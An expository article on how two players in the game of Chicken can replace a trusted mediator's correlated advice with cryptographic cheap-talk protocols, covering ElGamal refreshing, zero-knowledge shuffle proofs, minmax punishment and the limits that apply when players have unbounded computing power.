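# Replacing a trusted mediator by cryptography or by sealed envelopes when one player has unlimited computing power

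## What does a mediator add to a game?

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted outsider who advises the players of a game before they move. The mediator draws a pair of actions at random, from a distribution that both players know, and privately tells each player only their own action. The players are free to ignore this advice. Robert Aumann (1974) showed in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that such advice can bring both players higher payoffs than they could reach by choosing separately.

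A trusted mediator is not always available, so cryptographers have looked for ways for two players to produce the same advice themselves, by exchanging coded messages or shuffling sealed envelopes. Coded messages work as long as neither player can break the codes. A player with unlimited computing power can break many codes, and what the two can still achieve depends on which player has that power and what that player can read.

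### Games and their equilibria

A two-player game in strategic form consists of a list of actions for each player and two payoff functions, u₁ and u₂, which give each player a number for every pair of actions. Both players know the lists and the functions. They move simultaneously, and each wants to maximise its expected payoff. A player may also randomise, in which case its strategy is a probability distribution over its actions.

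A Nash equilibrium is a pair of independently chosen strategies, each a best reply to the other. If the strategies are s₁ and s₂, then u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(a, s₂) for every action a that player 1 could take instead, and the matching condition holds for player 2. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such pair.

The game of Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, where the one who swerves is the chicken. Each player either chickens out (C) or dares (D). Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, a survey of the ground between the two fields, use the following payoffs, with player 1's number first:

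| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The sensible outcome, (C,C), is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player whose opponent chickens out gets 5 by daring and only 4 by chickening out. There are three Nash equilibria. In (D,C), player 1 dares and player 2 chickens out, for payoffs of 5 and 1, and (C,D) is the reverse. In the third, each player privately tosses a fair coin to choose between C and D. Against an opponent who does this, C gives an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2 and D gives (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2, so neither player can gain by deviating. This equilibrium is fair, but the players crash a quarter of the time and average only 5/2 each.

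The players can improve on that by flipping a public coin and playing (D,C) if it lands heads and (C,D) if it lands tails. Each player's expected payoff is then 3, and neither gains by deviating after the flip, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. A public random choice among Nash equilibria is called a Nash lottery. The payoffs of all such lotteries form the convex hull of the Nash payoffs, which in Chicken is the triangle with corners (5, 1), (1, 5) and (5/2, 5/2). The two players' payoffs add up to at most 6 everywhere in that triangle.

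A mediator can achieve expected payoffs outside the triangle. Suppose it picks (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C) with probability 1/3 each and tells each player only its own action. If both obey, each player's expected payoff is (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3, for a total of 20/3.

Neither player can gain by disobeying the mediator if the other obeys. A player who hears D knows that the other heard C, since the mediator never recommends (D,D), so daring pays 5, the most the game offers. A player who hears C knows that the other is equally likely to have heard C or D, so obeying pays (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2 and daring pays the same, (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2. If the mediator chose (C,C) with a higher probability than each of the other two pairs, a player who hears C would rather dare, which is why 10/3 is the most that any mediator can secure for both players equally in this game.

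A distribution that passes this test is a correlated equilibrium: each player, knowing only its own recommended action, does best to obey. In symbols, write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator picks action a for player 1 and b for player 2. Then for every a that player 1 might hear and every alternative a′,

Σ p(a, b) u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) u₁(a′, b),

where both sums run over player 2's actions b. Player 2 has the matching condition. Every Nash equilibrium passes the test, and so does every Nash lottery. The extra equilibria are not always welcome ones. Dodis and Rabin point out that a mediator who mixes (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D) equally also gives advice that each player does best to follow, and it pays them 2 each, less than the private coins did.

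| Arrangement | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private coins (Nash) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/2 |
| Public coin (Nash lottery) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| Good mediator | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Bad mediator | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

One argument for correlated equilibrium does not depend on anyone giving advice. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that if all players start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a retrospective with the same title as Aumann's first paper, report that a vast majority of laboratory subjects follow a mediator's recommendations. Why they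 do so is harder to establish, so the experiments are only weak evidence that people make the calculation above.

### Why the advice has to be private

Aumann's 1974 example, which Forges and Ray retell, uses a random device instead of a person. The device produces one of three equally likely outputs. Player 1 learns only whether the first output came up, and player 2 learns only whether the third did. In Chicken, player 1 could dare on the first output and player 2 on the third, and both would chicken out on the second. That reproduces the good mediator exactly. When player 1 learns that the first output did not come up, it cannot tell the second from the third. It stays at C because it doesn't know whether player 2 will chicken out or dare.

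If the mediator instead announces both actions aloud, the announcement is (C,C) one time in three, and each player, sure that the other will yield, then prefers to dare and get 5 instead of 4. Players will obey a public announcement only if the announced pair is itself a Nash equilibrium, so public advice can achieve only lotteries over Nash equilibria. In Chicken, secrecy therefore raises each player's expected payoff by 1/3, from 3 to 10/3. Neither player cares about secrecy for its own sake. Dodis and Rabin observe that game theorists treat privacy as a means to an end, whereas cryptographers treat it as the goal.

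### Talk before play

Without a mediator, the players can only talk to each other. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) define cheap talk as plain conversation that is unmediated, non-binding and does not directly affect payoffs. It can still matter, because people act on what they hear. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she says how able she is and the firm believes her, but if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, her words carry no information. Ignoring talk altogether is always consistent with rational play.

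Before playing Chicken, the players can exchange messages for as long as they like. They then move and receive the payoffs in the table as before. Either player can stop talking but must still play the game. If both players have unlimited computing power, plain talk lets them reach only Nash lotteries. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, overcomes this limit by assuming that the players have limited computing power and encrypting their messages.

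### What a player can compute

Adding a ten-digit wheel to a combination lock gives the owner one more wheel to set but makes a thief's search ten times as long. In cryptography, the security parameter, typically the length of a key, corresponds to the number of wheels. A bounded player can run only randomised computations whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter (probabilistic polynomial time). It can open the lock with the combination, but if the lock has enough wheels, it cannot search for the combination. An unbounded player has no such limit and can try every combination.

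Computational security protects only against players with bounded computing power. Statistical security also protects against unbounded players, except with negligible probability, meaning a probability that eventually falls below 1 divided by any given power of the security parameter. Computational security is like locking a letter in a safe, where enough drilling will reach it. An example of statistical security is adding an enormous random number to a salary and publishing only the sum. Unless the sum lands at the very edge of its range, it fits every possible salary equally well, so no amount of computing will narrow the salary down.

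These definitions describe what happens as keys grow. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, warn that a problem can be hard in this sense and still be easy at the key sizes people use. So a player may be able to break a particular scheme without unlimited computing power.

Most computational security begins with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. A printed phone book is similar, since it takes seconds to find the number that belongs to a name and days to find the name that belongs to a number. The usual mathematical candidate is multiplying two large primes, because recovering them from the product is believed to be hard. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*, describe the existence of such functions as the minimal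 assumption, since almost any cryptographic task implies it. It remains an assumption in their account because a proof would also have to show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve.

### Commitments, oblivious transfer and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is the digital version of a sealed note. Damgård and Nielsen describe it as a slip of paper in a padlocked box, which the sender hands over while keeping the key. The receiver cannot see what the slip says (the commitment is hiding), and the sender can no longer change it (the commitment is binding). They illustrate its use with a story from the computer scientist Manuel Blum, in which Alice and Bob are divorcing by telephone and want to toss a coin for the car. Alice picks heads or tails at random and sends her choice in a locked box. Bob then announces his own random choice, and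 Alice opens the box. If the choices match, she gets the car. The toss needs both properties, because Bob could always avoid a match if he could see Alice's choice, and Alice could always force one if she could change it.

Damgård and Nielsen show that no commitment between two parties can be secure against both an unbounded Alice and an unbounded Bob. Suppose Alice has committed to heads by sending a string of digits. If no choice of her random numbers could have produced the same string from tails, Bob can try them all and conclude that she chose heads. The commitment therefore hides her choice only if some random numbers would produce the same string from tails. But then an unbounded Alice can find those numbers and open the string as tails. The argument applies to any exchange in which each party sees everything the other sends.

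A commitment scheme can have statistical hiding and computational binding, or the reverse, and Haitner and colleagues completed the proof that one-way functions suffice for both versions. Cryptographers usually prefer statistical hiding, because binding matters only while the protocol runs, whereas a secret may have to last for decades. This reason is much weaker in a game played once, because the advice must stay secret only until both players have moved.

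Oblivious transfer solves the different problem of handing something over without knowing what was handed over. For example, a seller delivers ten locked boxes to a buyer whose key opens only one. The buyer gets what is in that box and learns nothing about the other nine, and the seller never finds out which one the buyer opened. The name comes from *How to Exchange Secrets with Oblivious Transfer* (1981) by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, who wanted two people to be able to swap passwords without a trusted third party. In Rabin's original version, a single item arrived with probability 1/2, and the sender could not tell whether it had.

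A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and conveys nothing more. Damgård and Nielsen begin with the example of logging in to a computer. Users normally send a password, which an eavesdropper can copy, although the host only needs to find out whether the user knows the secret. The host could instead encrypt a random message that only the user's secret key can decrypt, and the user could send back the decrypted message. This is better, but a dishonest host could send an encrypted message that it had intercepted elsewhere, and the user would decrypt it. Damgård and Nielsen fix this with a commitment, which works like a locked box. The user sends the answer in the box, the host reveals the message it started from, and the user opens the box only if the two match. This convinces an honest host, while a dishonest host that can't reveal the message is left with a box it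 cannot open. Players who have to produce their own advice can use such proofs to show that they followed the procedure without revealing what they learned from it.

### The mediator's job without the mediator

In Chicken, the mediator picks a pair of moves honestly and tells each player only their own. It is not obvious that the players can do either for themselves. If they exchange messages instead, everything that determines the advice passes between two people who are each supposed to know only part of it. Codes can keep the rest hidden if both players have limited computing power. But if player 1 can break the code that protects player 2's advice, player 1 will know when both have been advised to play C, and will then dare.

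## How can two players replace the mediator with encryption?

Two players who cannot break codes can replace the mediator by talking before the game. Dodis and colleagues proved in 2000 that such players can reach the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium this way. In Chicken, this gives each player 10/3, the same as with the good mediator. One player shuffles and encrypts the list of action pairs, the other picks a pair without being able to read it, and each learns only its own action.

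### The theorem

For any two-player game G, the extended game G′ is G preceded by as much conversation as the players like. A strategy for G′ is a program that determines what to send at every point in the conversation, how to respond to an improper message from the other player, and which action to take at the end. Both players' programs must run in probabilistic polynomial time in the security parameter k, while the size of G stays fixed as k grows.

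Nash's definition is slightly too strict for such programs. A player can always guess the other's secret key, and there is a minute chance that the guess is right, so some deviation nearly always gains a little. Dodis and colleagues therefore define a computational Nash equilibrium as a pair of efficient strategies (σ₁, σ₂) such that, for every efficient strategy σ₁′ that player 1 could use instead,

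u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + negl(k),

with the matching condition for player 2. Here negl(k) stands for a negligible function of k. If a player guesses a 100-bit key at random and would gain 4 points from being right, the guess is worth about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ points on average. The definition assumes that no one deviates for so little.

With this definition, they proved that if secure two-party computation is possible, then for every correlated equilibrium of G there is a computational Nash equilibrium of G′ that gives each player the same expected payoff as the correlated equilibrium.

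Secure computation means working out a joint result without revealing anything else. Dodis and Rabin give the example of an auction in which the bidders want to find the highest bid and keep the losing bids secret. A trusted auctioneer could do this. A protocol that replaces the auctioneer is secure if no one can learn or influence more through it than they could with the auctioneer. A mediator similarly computes a random pair of actions and tells each player only their own. Cryptographers have had general protocols for such tasks since the 1980s, but with two players, all of them assume that certain problems are hard to solve.

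Dodis and colleagues concede that the theorem looks almost trivial to a cryptographer, but the game setting complicates it. Cryptography normally protects an honest player from a malicious one, whereas in a game both players are selfish and follow the protocol only if it benefits them. Catching a cheater is also not enough, because the cheater still chooses an action and receives the resulting payoff.

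Talk cannot achieve more than a mediator can, because a mediator could privately simulate both sides of the conversation and then tell each player which action they would have ended up choosing. Every Nash equilibrium of the extended game therefore corresponds to a correlated equilibrium of the original one. In Chicken, for example, no protocol can get both players to choose C every time, because each would switch to D at the last moment.

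Players can reach (C,C) every time if they can also stake money. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo have both players leave a deposit with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that neither player controls. The contract publicly announces a pair of actions, and after the game each player reports whether the other complied. A player reported for not complying loses the deposit. With deposits of 2 in Chicken, a player who dares after the contract has announced (C,C) gains 1 point but loses 2. The advice then doesn't need to be secret, but this is no longer cheap talk, since the deposits change the payoffs.

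### Encryption that anyone can refresh

In Chicken, the good mediator picks at random from a list of three pairs, (D,C), (C,D) and (C,C). To replace the mediator, the players have to pick a random pair from the list so that player 1 learns only the first entry and player 2 only the second. Dodis and colleagues call this problem Correlated Element Selection. If one pair should come up twice as often as another, the players write it on the list twice.

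The solution needs an encryption scheme in which anyone can turn a ciphertext (an encrypted message) into a new ciphertext of the same message without being able to read the message. No one can match the new ciphertext to the old one.

Dodis and colleagues call a scheme with this property blindable. In general, anyone who has a ciphertext of a message m can produce a random ciphertext of m + m′, for any m′ they choose, and can combine two such changes into one. Their final protocol uses only m′ = 0, which refreshes the ciphertext without changing the message.

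ElGamal encryption is an example. It is a public-key scheme, so anyone can encrypt with the public key and only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Dodis and colleagues set it up as follows, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime p:

- **Keys:** Choose p so that p = 2q + 1 for another prime q, and choose a number g whose powers run through the q non-zero squares modulo p. The secret key is a random exponent x. The public key is h = gˣ, together with p and g.
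- **Encryption:** To encrypt m, which must be one of those squares, pick a random exponent r and send the pair (gʳ, hʳm).
- **Decryption:** Given a pair (s, t), compute t/sˣ. This gives back m because sˣ = gʳˣ = hʳ.
- **Refreshing:** Pick a new random exponent r′ and replace (s, t) by (s·gʳ′, t·hʳ′). The result is an encryption of m with exponent r + r′.

Because r′ is random, r + r′ modulo q is random too, so the new pair looks like a fresh encryption of m. Refreshing requires only the public key. Messages here are combined by multiplication, so "adding 0" means multiplying by 1.

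For example, let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, and let the secret key be x = 5. Then h = 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. Let the number 4 stand for D. Encrypting it with r = 3 gives the pair (8, 18). Anyone can refresh this pair with r′ = 4 to get (13, 16), which looks unrelated to the first pair but still decrypts to 4.

A player can find x in this small example by trying all eleven possibilities, but with primes of many hundreds of digits the same search would take a bounded player far too long. ElGamal's secrecy depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that a bounded player who sees g, gˣ and gʳ cannot tell gˣʳ from a random power of g. Since gˣʳ is the factor that masks the message m, the player learns nothing useful about m.

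The protocol does not depend on this particular assumption. Dodis and colleagues also use the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, which encrypts one bit at a time, enough for an action in Chicken. It encrypts 0 as a random square modulo a product of two large primes, and 1 as a random non-square chosen from those that are hard to tell from squares without knowing the primes. Multiplying by another random square refreshes the ciphertext.

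### Picking a pair in Chicken

The two players take different roles. Player 1 is the Preparer, who encrypts the list, and player 2 is the Chooser, who picks from it. Suppose that the Preparer has shuffled the list into this order:

| Position | Preparer's action | Chooser's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 | C | D |

The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The Preparer encrypts all six entries separately, using its own public key, and sends the Chooser the three pairs of ciphertexts in the shuffled order. The Chooser knows which three pairs are on the list but cannot tell which is where.
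2. The Chooser picks a position at random, say position 2. It takes the first ciphertext there, refreshes it and sends it back.
3. The Preparer decrypts what it has received and finds D. This is its advice.
4. The Preparer then reveals the whole second column in the shuffled order (C, C, D), along with the random numbers that it used to encrypt each entry.
5. The Chooser looks at position 2 and finds C, which is its own advice. To check it, the Chooser encrypts C with the random number that the Preparer revealed and compares the result with the ciphertext from step 1.

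The Preparer has D, so it knows that the Chooser has C, but it would have known this with the mediator too. If the Chooser had picked position 1 or 3, the Preparer would have found C. The refreshed ciphertext could then have come from either position, so the Preparer would not have known whether the Chooser had C or D.

The Chooser knows that its own action is C at positions 1 and 2. The Preparer's actions at those positions are C and D, but their order is still encrypted. The Chooser therefore considers the Preparer equally likely to have C or D, as it would after hearing C from the mediator. If it had picked position 3, it would have known that the Preparer had C, again as with the mediator. Only the Preparer's secret depends on the encryption remaining unbroken.

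Neither player can steer the outcome, because all three pairs are equally likely as long as one player chooses at random and the other cannot see that choice in time to respond to it. The Chooser doesn't know which pair the Preparer has put in which position, so picking position 2 every time would not help it. If the Preparer always used the same order, the Chooser's random pick would still make the three pairs equally likely.

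In step 4, the Preparer reveals the second column so that the Chooser can check the answer. A simpler version is safe only if both players follow the steps. In that version, the Chooser masks its own ciphertext by adding a random number to the hidden message, the Preparer decrypts the masked message and sends it back, and the Chooser subtracts the number. (The same trick gives a simple form of oblivious transfer, since the Preparer never learns which item it has decrypted.) But a dishonest Preparer could return a false value. The most direct way to prove an answer right would be to reveal the random number behind the masked ciphertext, but with ElGamal the Preparer cannot work that number out, because the Chooser's masking has changed it. Revealing the second column avoids this problem, since the Preparer chose the random numbers for those ciphertexts itself. The Chooser already knew that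 the column contained two Cs and a D, so it learns only their order, which gives it no more information about the Preparer's action than its own advice does.

### Making both players follow the steps

A dishonest Preparer could encrypt three different numbers in the first column instead of C, D and C. When it decrypted the Chooser's ciphertext, it would learn from the number which position the Chooser had picked, and therefore the Chooser's action. The Chooser would not notice, because it never sees the first column decrypted.

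A dishonest Chooser could ignore the list, encrypt C with the public key, and send that in step 2. The Preparer would decrypt it and play C, so the Chooser could win every time by daring.

Dodis and colleagues prevent both tricks with zero-knowledge proofs. After step 1, the Preparer proves that its ciphertexts encrypt the agreed list in a shuffled order and that it knows the shuffle. After step 2, the Chooser proves that its ciphertext is a refreshed copy of one from the first column, without revealing which one.

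Both proofs build on a method for showing that two lists of ciphertexts, X and Y, contain the same messages in a different order. The prover shuffles and refreshes Y to make a third list, Z, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier tosses a coin and, depending on the result, asks the prover to show how Z matches X or how Z matches Y. An honest prover can do either. If X and Y contain different messages, Z can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time. Each answer shows only a fresh random shuffle, so the verifier never learns how X and Y correspond. A cheating prover's chance of passing 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

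In the Preparer's proof, X is the agreed list encrypted with all the random numbers set to zero, which both players can compute, and Y is the list from step 1. The Chooser's proof takes less computation. The Chooser shuffles and refreshes the whole first column to make Z, then shows either how Z matches the column or how the single ciphertext it sent matches one entry of Z. The second answer involves one ciphertext instead of the whole list, which on average halves the work.

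Playing the rounds one at a time would take many messages, so Dodis and colleagues run them all at once. In the Preparer's proof, the Chooser must then commit to its coin tosses before it sees any of the lists Z. Otherwise it could choose the tosses to suit the lists, and the proof would no longer be guaranteed to reveal nothing. The commitment has a trapdoor, which is information that lets its holder open the commitment to either value. The Preparer holds the trapdoor and reveals it only with its final answers. The Chooser's proof doesn't need this commitment because it only has to hide which ciphertext the Chooser picked.

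The Chooser must also check the Preparer's public key, because a badly made key could let the Preparer open the second column in more than one way, or recognise a ciphertext after the Chooser refreshes it. With ElGamal, the Chooser can check for itself that p and q are primes, that p = 2q + 1 and that g has order q. Goldwasser–Micali keys can require a further proof.

Dodis and colleagues overlap the proofs with the other steps, so the whole protocol takes five messages however long the list is. For a list of n pairs, the Preparer's proof takes about nk refreshing operations, where k is also the number of rounds in each proof. The Chooser's proof takes about nk/2, for a total of about 3nk/2. For Chicken with 40 rounds, the total is about 180 operations.

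### Why obeying is an equilibrium

The proofs expose cheating but do not deter it. For that, Dodis and colleagues add a punishment to each player's strategy. If player 1 breaks the rules or stops responding, player 2 abandons the protocol and plays whatever holds player 1 to the lowest payoff that can be forced on it. This payoff is the minmax value,

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a of u₁(a, s₂).

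To punish player 1, player 2 chooses the strategy s₂ that minimizes player 1's payoff from the best reply a. Player 1 punishes player 2 in the same way.

In Chicken, suppose that player 2 plays C (chickens out) with probability z and D (dares) otherwise. Player 1 then gets 1 + 3z by playing C and 5z by playing D. The larger of the two is smallest when z = 0, so player 2 minimizes player 1's best payoff by always playing D. Player 1's best response is C, which gives v₁ = 1.

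A milder punishment might not be enough, because the Preparer learns its advice first. If it hears D, it expects 5 and continues. If it hears C, it expects only 5/2 and may prefer to break off before the Chooser learns anything. Dodis and Rabin consider the case where the other player responds by drawing its action with the usual overall probabilities, 2/3 for C and 1/3 for D. A Preparer who breaks off and plays D then gets 5 × 2/3 = 10/3 on average. By continuing after D and breaking off after C, it would get 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 10/3 = 35/9, or about 3.9, which is more than the 10/3 it gets by being honest. With the minmax punishment, breaking off after C gives the Preparer only 1, compared with 5/2 for continuing, so it has no reason to break off.

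The punishment must therefore be no better than the payoff the player expects after each piece of advice it could receive, including the most disappointing. One version of the paper by Dodis and colleagues establishes only that the punishment is worse than the average payoff of the correlated equilibrium, which is not enough. Their CRYPTO paper states the stronger condition, which always holds.

Suppose that the mediator advises player 1 to play a. From this, player 1 can work out how likely player 2 is to take each action. Call this distribution s₂(·|a). Since the mediator's advice forms a correlated equilibrium, a is a best reply to it, and player 1 expects

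μ₁(a) = max over a′ of u₁(a′, s₂(·|a)).

A punisher could play that same distribution, but picks whichever one is worst for player 1. Player 1's payoff can therefore only be lower or equal, so μ₁(a) ≥ v₁.

The rest of the proof compares the protocol with an imaginary mediator who advises player 1 first and lets it stop the process before player 2 hears anything. Because the protocol is secure, a bounded player 1 that cheats can achieve only what it could also achieve with this mediator, apart from a difference too small for any bounded observer to detect. So cheating cannot earn player 1 noticeably more in the protocol than it could earn with the mediator, since otherwise an observer could tell the two apart from the payoffs.

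With this mediator, player 1 has no reason to halt, because it would be punished and get at most v₁, whereas continuing gives it at least v₁ whatever the advice was. If it never halts, it is playing the original game with an ordinary mediator, where following the advice is its best choice. The same argument applies to player 2. Since neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating, running the protocol and then following the advice is a computational Nash equilibrium.

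Cryptographers usually treat early stopping as a serious weakness of two-party protocols, since one player may get its result and leave the other without one. Here, a player who stops early must still play the game, against an opponent who now wants to hold that player's payoff down. The argument assumes that the opponent will do this even in games where it also lowers the opponent's own payoff.

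### Other protocols for the same job

The economists Urbano and Vila (2002) made a similar claim in *Computational Complexity and Communication*. They also used cryptography, and described a way to reach every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs (whole numbers or fractions). Profitable deviations would exist, but they would be too complicated for the players to compute. Teague (2008), in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*, a comment on that paper, found a flaw in the construction. Economists still cite Urbano and Vila's result alongside that of Dodis and colleagues, as Blume (2025) does in *Correlation through Language Games*. The flaw does not affect the theorem of Dodis and colleagues, because they use a different protocol and prove its security separately.

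Their protocol becomes slow when some pairs are much likelier than others. To give one pair a probability of one in a million, the players would need a list with a million lines. Probabilities written with ℓ binary digits can require as many as 2^ℓ lines. Vanessa Teague proposed a faster protocol for such cases in 2004, but Atallah, Blanton and colleagues (2007) point out in *Efficient Correlated Action Selection* that the work it requires also grows exponentially with ℓ in the worst case. Teague's protocol relies on a technique called cut-and-choose, which still leaves a cheat some chance of success, so the players have to do more work as the stakes rise to keep cheating unprofitable.

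Atallah and colleagues avoid the long list by representing the pairs as segments of a line of length 2^ℓ, with each segment's length proportional to its pair's probability. Both players shuffle the encrypted segments, and each contributes a secret random number. The sum of the two numbers (wrapping around to zero if it passes the end) marks a point on the line. The players find the segment containing that point by binary search, making each comparison under encryption. They learn where the segment is in the shuffled order but not which pair it represents. Neither player holds the whole decryption key, so each needs the other's help to decrypt its own action.

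With m pairs, the work grows in proportion to mℓ. For three pairs and 20-digit probabilities, mℓ is 60, while the full list could have over a million lines. Each unit of work takes more computation than refreshing one ciphertext, and Atallah and colleagues still recommend the 2000 protocol when all the pairs are equally likely.

More recently, Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues moved the task to a blockchain in *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*. In one of their two protocols, player 1 gets its action from a service that supplies secret random numbers and can prove that no one has altered them. The players then determine player 2's action by oblivious transfer, with a smart contract passing the messages. Unlike Hubáček and Yeo's contract, this one keeps each player's advice private.

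All of these private protocols work because a player can receive a message without being able to read it. Blume gets the same effect without encryption, in a version of Chicken where chickening out against a daring opponent pays 2 instead of 1. Pam is a physician and Leo is a lawyer, and each understands the other's jargon with probability 2/3. They speak at the same moment, Pam choosing one of two medical terms at random and Leo one of two legal terms. Together, the two terms act as a coin toss that decides who dares. A player who doesn't understand the other's term doesn't know the result, and so chickens out. The outcomes (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) then each occur a third of the time, as with the good mediator, and each player averages 11/3 instead of the 7/2 that a public coin would give. The method doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem, but it requires that both players sometimes fail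 to understand what they hear and that neither knows whether the other has understood.

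## Which payoffs need which hardness assumption?

In Chicken, the encryption protocol gives each player 10/3, while a public coin toss gives 3. The protocol requires public-key encryption that neither player can break. A coin toss requires much weaker cryptography, or none if the players can speak at the same moment. If both players can break every code, they can achieve only the payoffs of such public lotteries, however long they talk.

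### Why unbounded players reach only Nash lotteries

Suppose two players with unlimited computing power exchange messages before playing a game G. Player 1 has private random numbers r₁ and player 2 has private random numbers r₂, which are independent of r₁. The transcript t is the list of all the messages. Each player knows the other's strategy but not the other's random numbers.

Whatever player 1 sends depends only on r₁ and on the earlier messages. For any transcript t, there is therefore a set R₁(t) of random numbers with which player 1 would have sent its half of t in response to the other half. There is a similar set R₂(t) for player 2. The conversation produces t exactly when r₁ lies in R₁(t) and r₂ lies in R₂(t). Seeing t reveals something about r₁ and something about r₂, but it creates no link between them:

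P(r₁, r₂ | t) = P(r₁ | t) · P(r₂ | t).

Player 1 chooses its action from r₁ and t, and player 2 from r₂ and t, so their actions are also independent given t.

An unbounded player 1 can go through every value in R₂(t) and work out how likely player 2 is to take each action. If its own planned action were not a best reply to those probabilities, it would switch, and so would player 2 in the same position. After every transcript that can occur, the players must therefore play some Nash equilibrium e(t) of G. Before the conversation, player i expects

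Σ P(t) uᵢ(e(t)),

where the sum runs over all transcripts. This is a weighted average of Nash payoffs, so it lies in their convex hull.

In Chicken, the good mediator never recommends (D,D). Two players who only talk choose their actions independently after the conversation, so they can rule out (D,D) only if, after every transcript, at least one of them is certain to play C. The other player's best reply is then D, so every conversation ends in (C,D) or (D,C) and never in (C,C).

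Dodis and colleagues credit this limit to Imre Bárány, whose *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* also proves that plain conversation can replace the mediator with at least four players. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, explain that two players in a plain conversation cannot imitate a mediator's private advice because both know every message.

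With encryption, the first half of the proof still holds but the second half does not. In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, the transcript contains an encrypted copy of the Preparer's action. When that action is C, the Chooser is equally likely to have C or D, and the two actions are independent given the transcript. But they are not a Nash equilibrium, because the best reply to C is D. A bounded Chooser has enough information to work this out but cannot do the computation.

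In the same way, the physician and the lawyer in Blume's example can reach an outcome that no Nash lottery produces, because a player who doesn't understand a term cannot act on it. Blume proves that players can reach such an outcome in any game with two strict Nash equilibria (ones in which each player would lose by switching), if one player has even a small chance of not understanding the messages.

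### Tossing a coin by talking

Unbounded players can reach every Nash lottery if they can speak at the same moment. Each privately picks 0 or 1 at random, and both announce their bits at once. They then take the XOR, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. In Chicken, they could play (D,C) on 0 and (C,D) on 1. If either player picks its bit fairly, the XOR is fair, because the other player must choose before hearing that bit, so neither can shift the odds alone. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, and Blume traces it to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns.

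A player could also refuse to announce anything. Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013), in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, then let the other player's bit decide. Since that bit is fair, a player gains nothing by staying silent. The players can get other odds by tossing repeatedly. For a lottery with three equally likely results, they can toss twice, assign three of the four combinations to the results, and start again if the fourth comes up. Simultaneous talk therefore gives unbounded players exactly the convex hull of the Nash payoffs, which Wang and colleagues derive from the work of Aumann and Hart.

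The toss fails if the players take turns, because once player 1 has announced its bit, player 2 can choose the bit that makes the XOR equal 1, and then dare.

Exchanging more messages does not help. Suppose that the messages determine the result, and that player 1 wants 0 and player 2 wants 1. Before the last message, either the player about to speak can produce the result it wants, or the other player is sure to win. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so one player can force its preferred result from the start, just as one side can force a win in any finite board game without draws or dice. *A quantum protocol for sampling correlated equilibria unconditionally and without a mediator* (Kerenidis and Zhang, 2011) describes it as well known that, without computational assumptions, one player can always get the result it wants with certainty.

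Blume considers players who care only about their payoffs, assuming that no player is indifferent between any two Nash equilibria and that the conversation has a fixed number of rounds. The last speaker will send only messages that lead to the equilibrium it likes best among those still available. The previous speaker can predict this, so it also chooses messages that lead to a single equilibrium, and by induction the whole conversation leads to one. In Chicken, players who take turns can therefore get only (5, 1), (1, 5) or (5/2, 5/2), and no mixture of these.

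A player who is indifferent between two equilibria can choose one for both players by tossing a coin, without cryptography or simultaneous messages. Suppose each player has two actions, and the payoffs are (2, 1) if they play one matching pair, (2, 3) if they play the other, and (0, 0) if their actions don't match. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Player 1 gets 2 in either, so it can toss the coin in private and truthfully announce which one to play. Each player's expected payoff is then 2.

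This lottery is of little use, since the second equilibrium is just as good for player 1 and better for player 2. Wang and colleagues point out that whatever payoffs unbounded players can reach by taking turns sending messages, some Nash equilibrium always gives both of them at least as much. A player must expect the same payoff from each message it might send, or it would send only the better ones. At least one of those messages leaves the other player no worse off, and choosing such a message at every turn leads to a Nash equilibrium that is at least as good for both.

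### What one-way functions add

When a game uses a one-way function, who wins can depend on a player's computing power. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) gives an example in which player 1 picks a number x and announces f(x), where f is one-way and never gives the same value for two different numbers. Player 2 wins if it can name x. An unbounded player 2 always wins, because it can try every number. If player 1 picks x at random, a bounded player 2 almost always loses.

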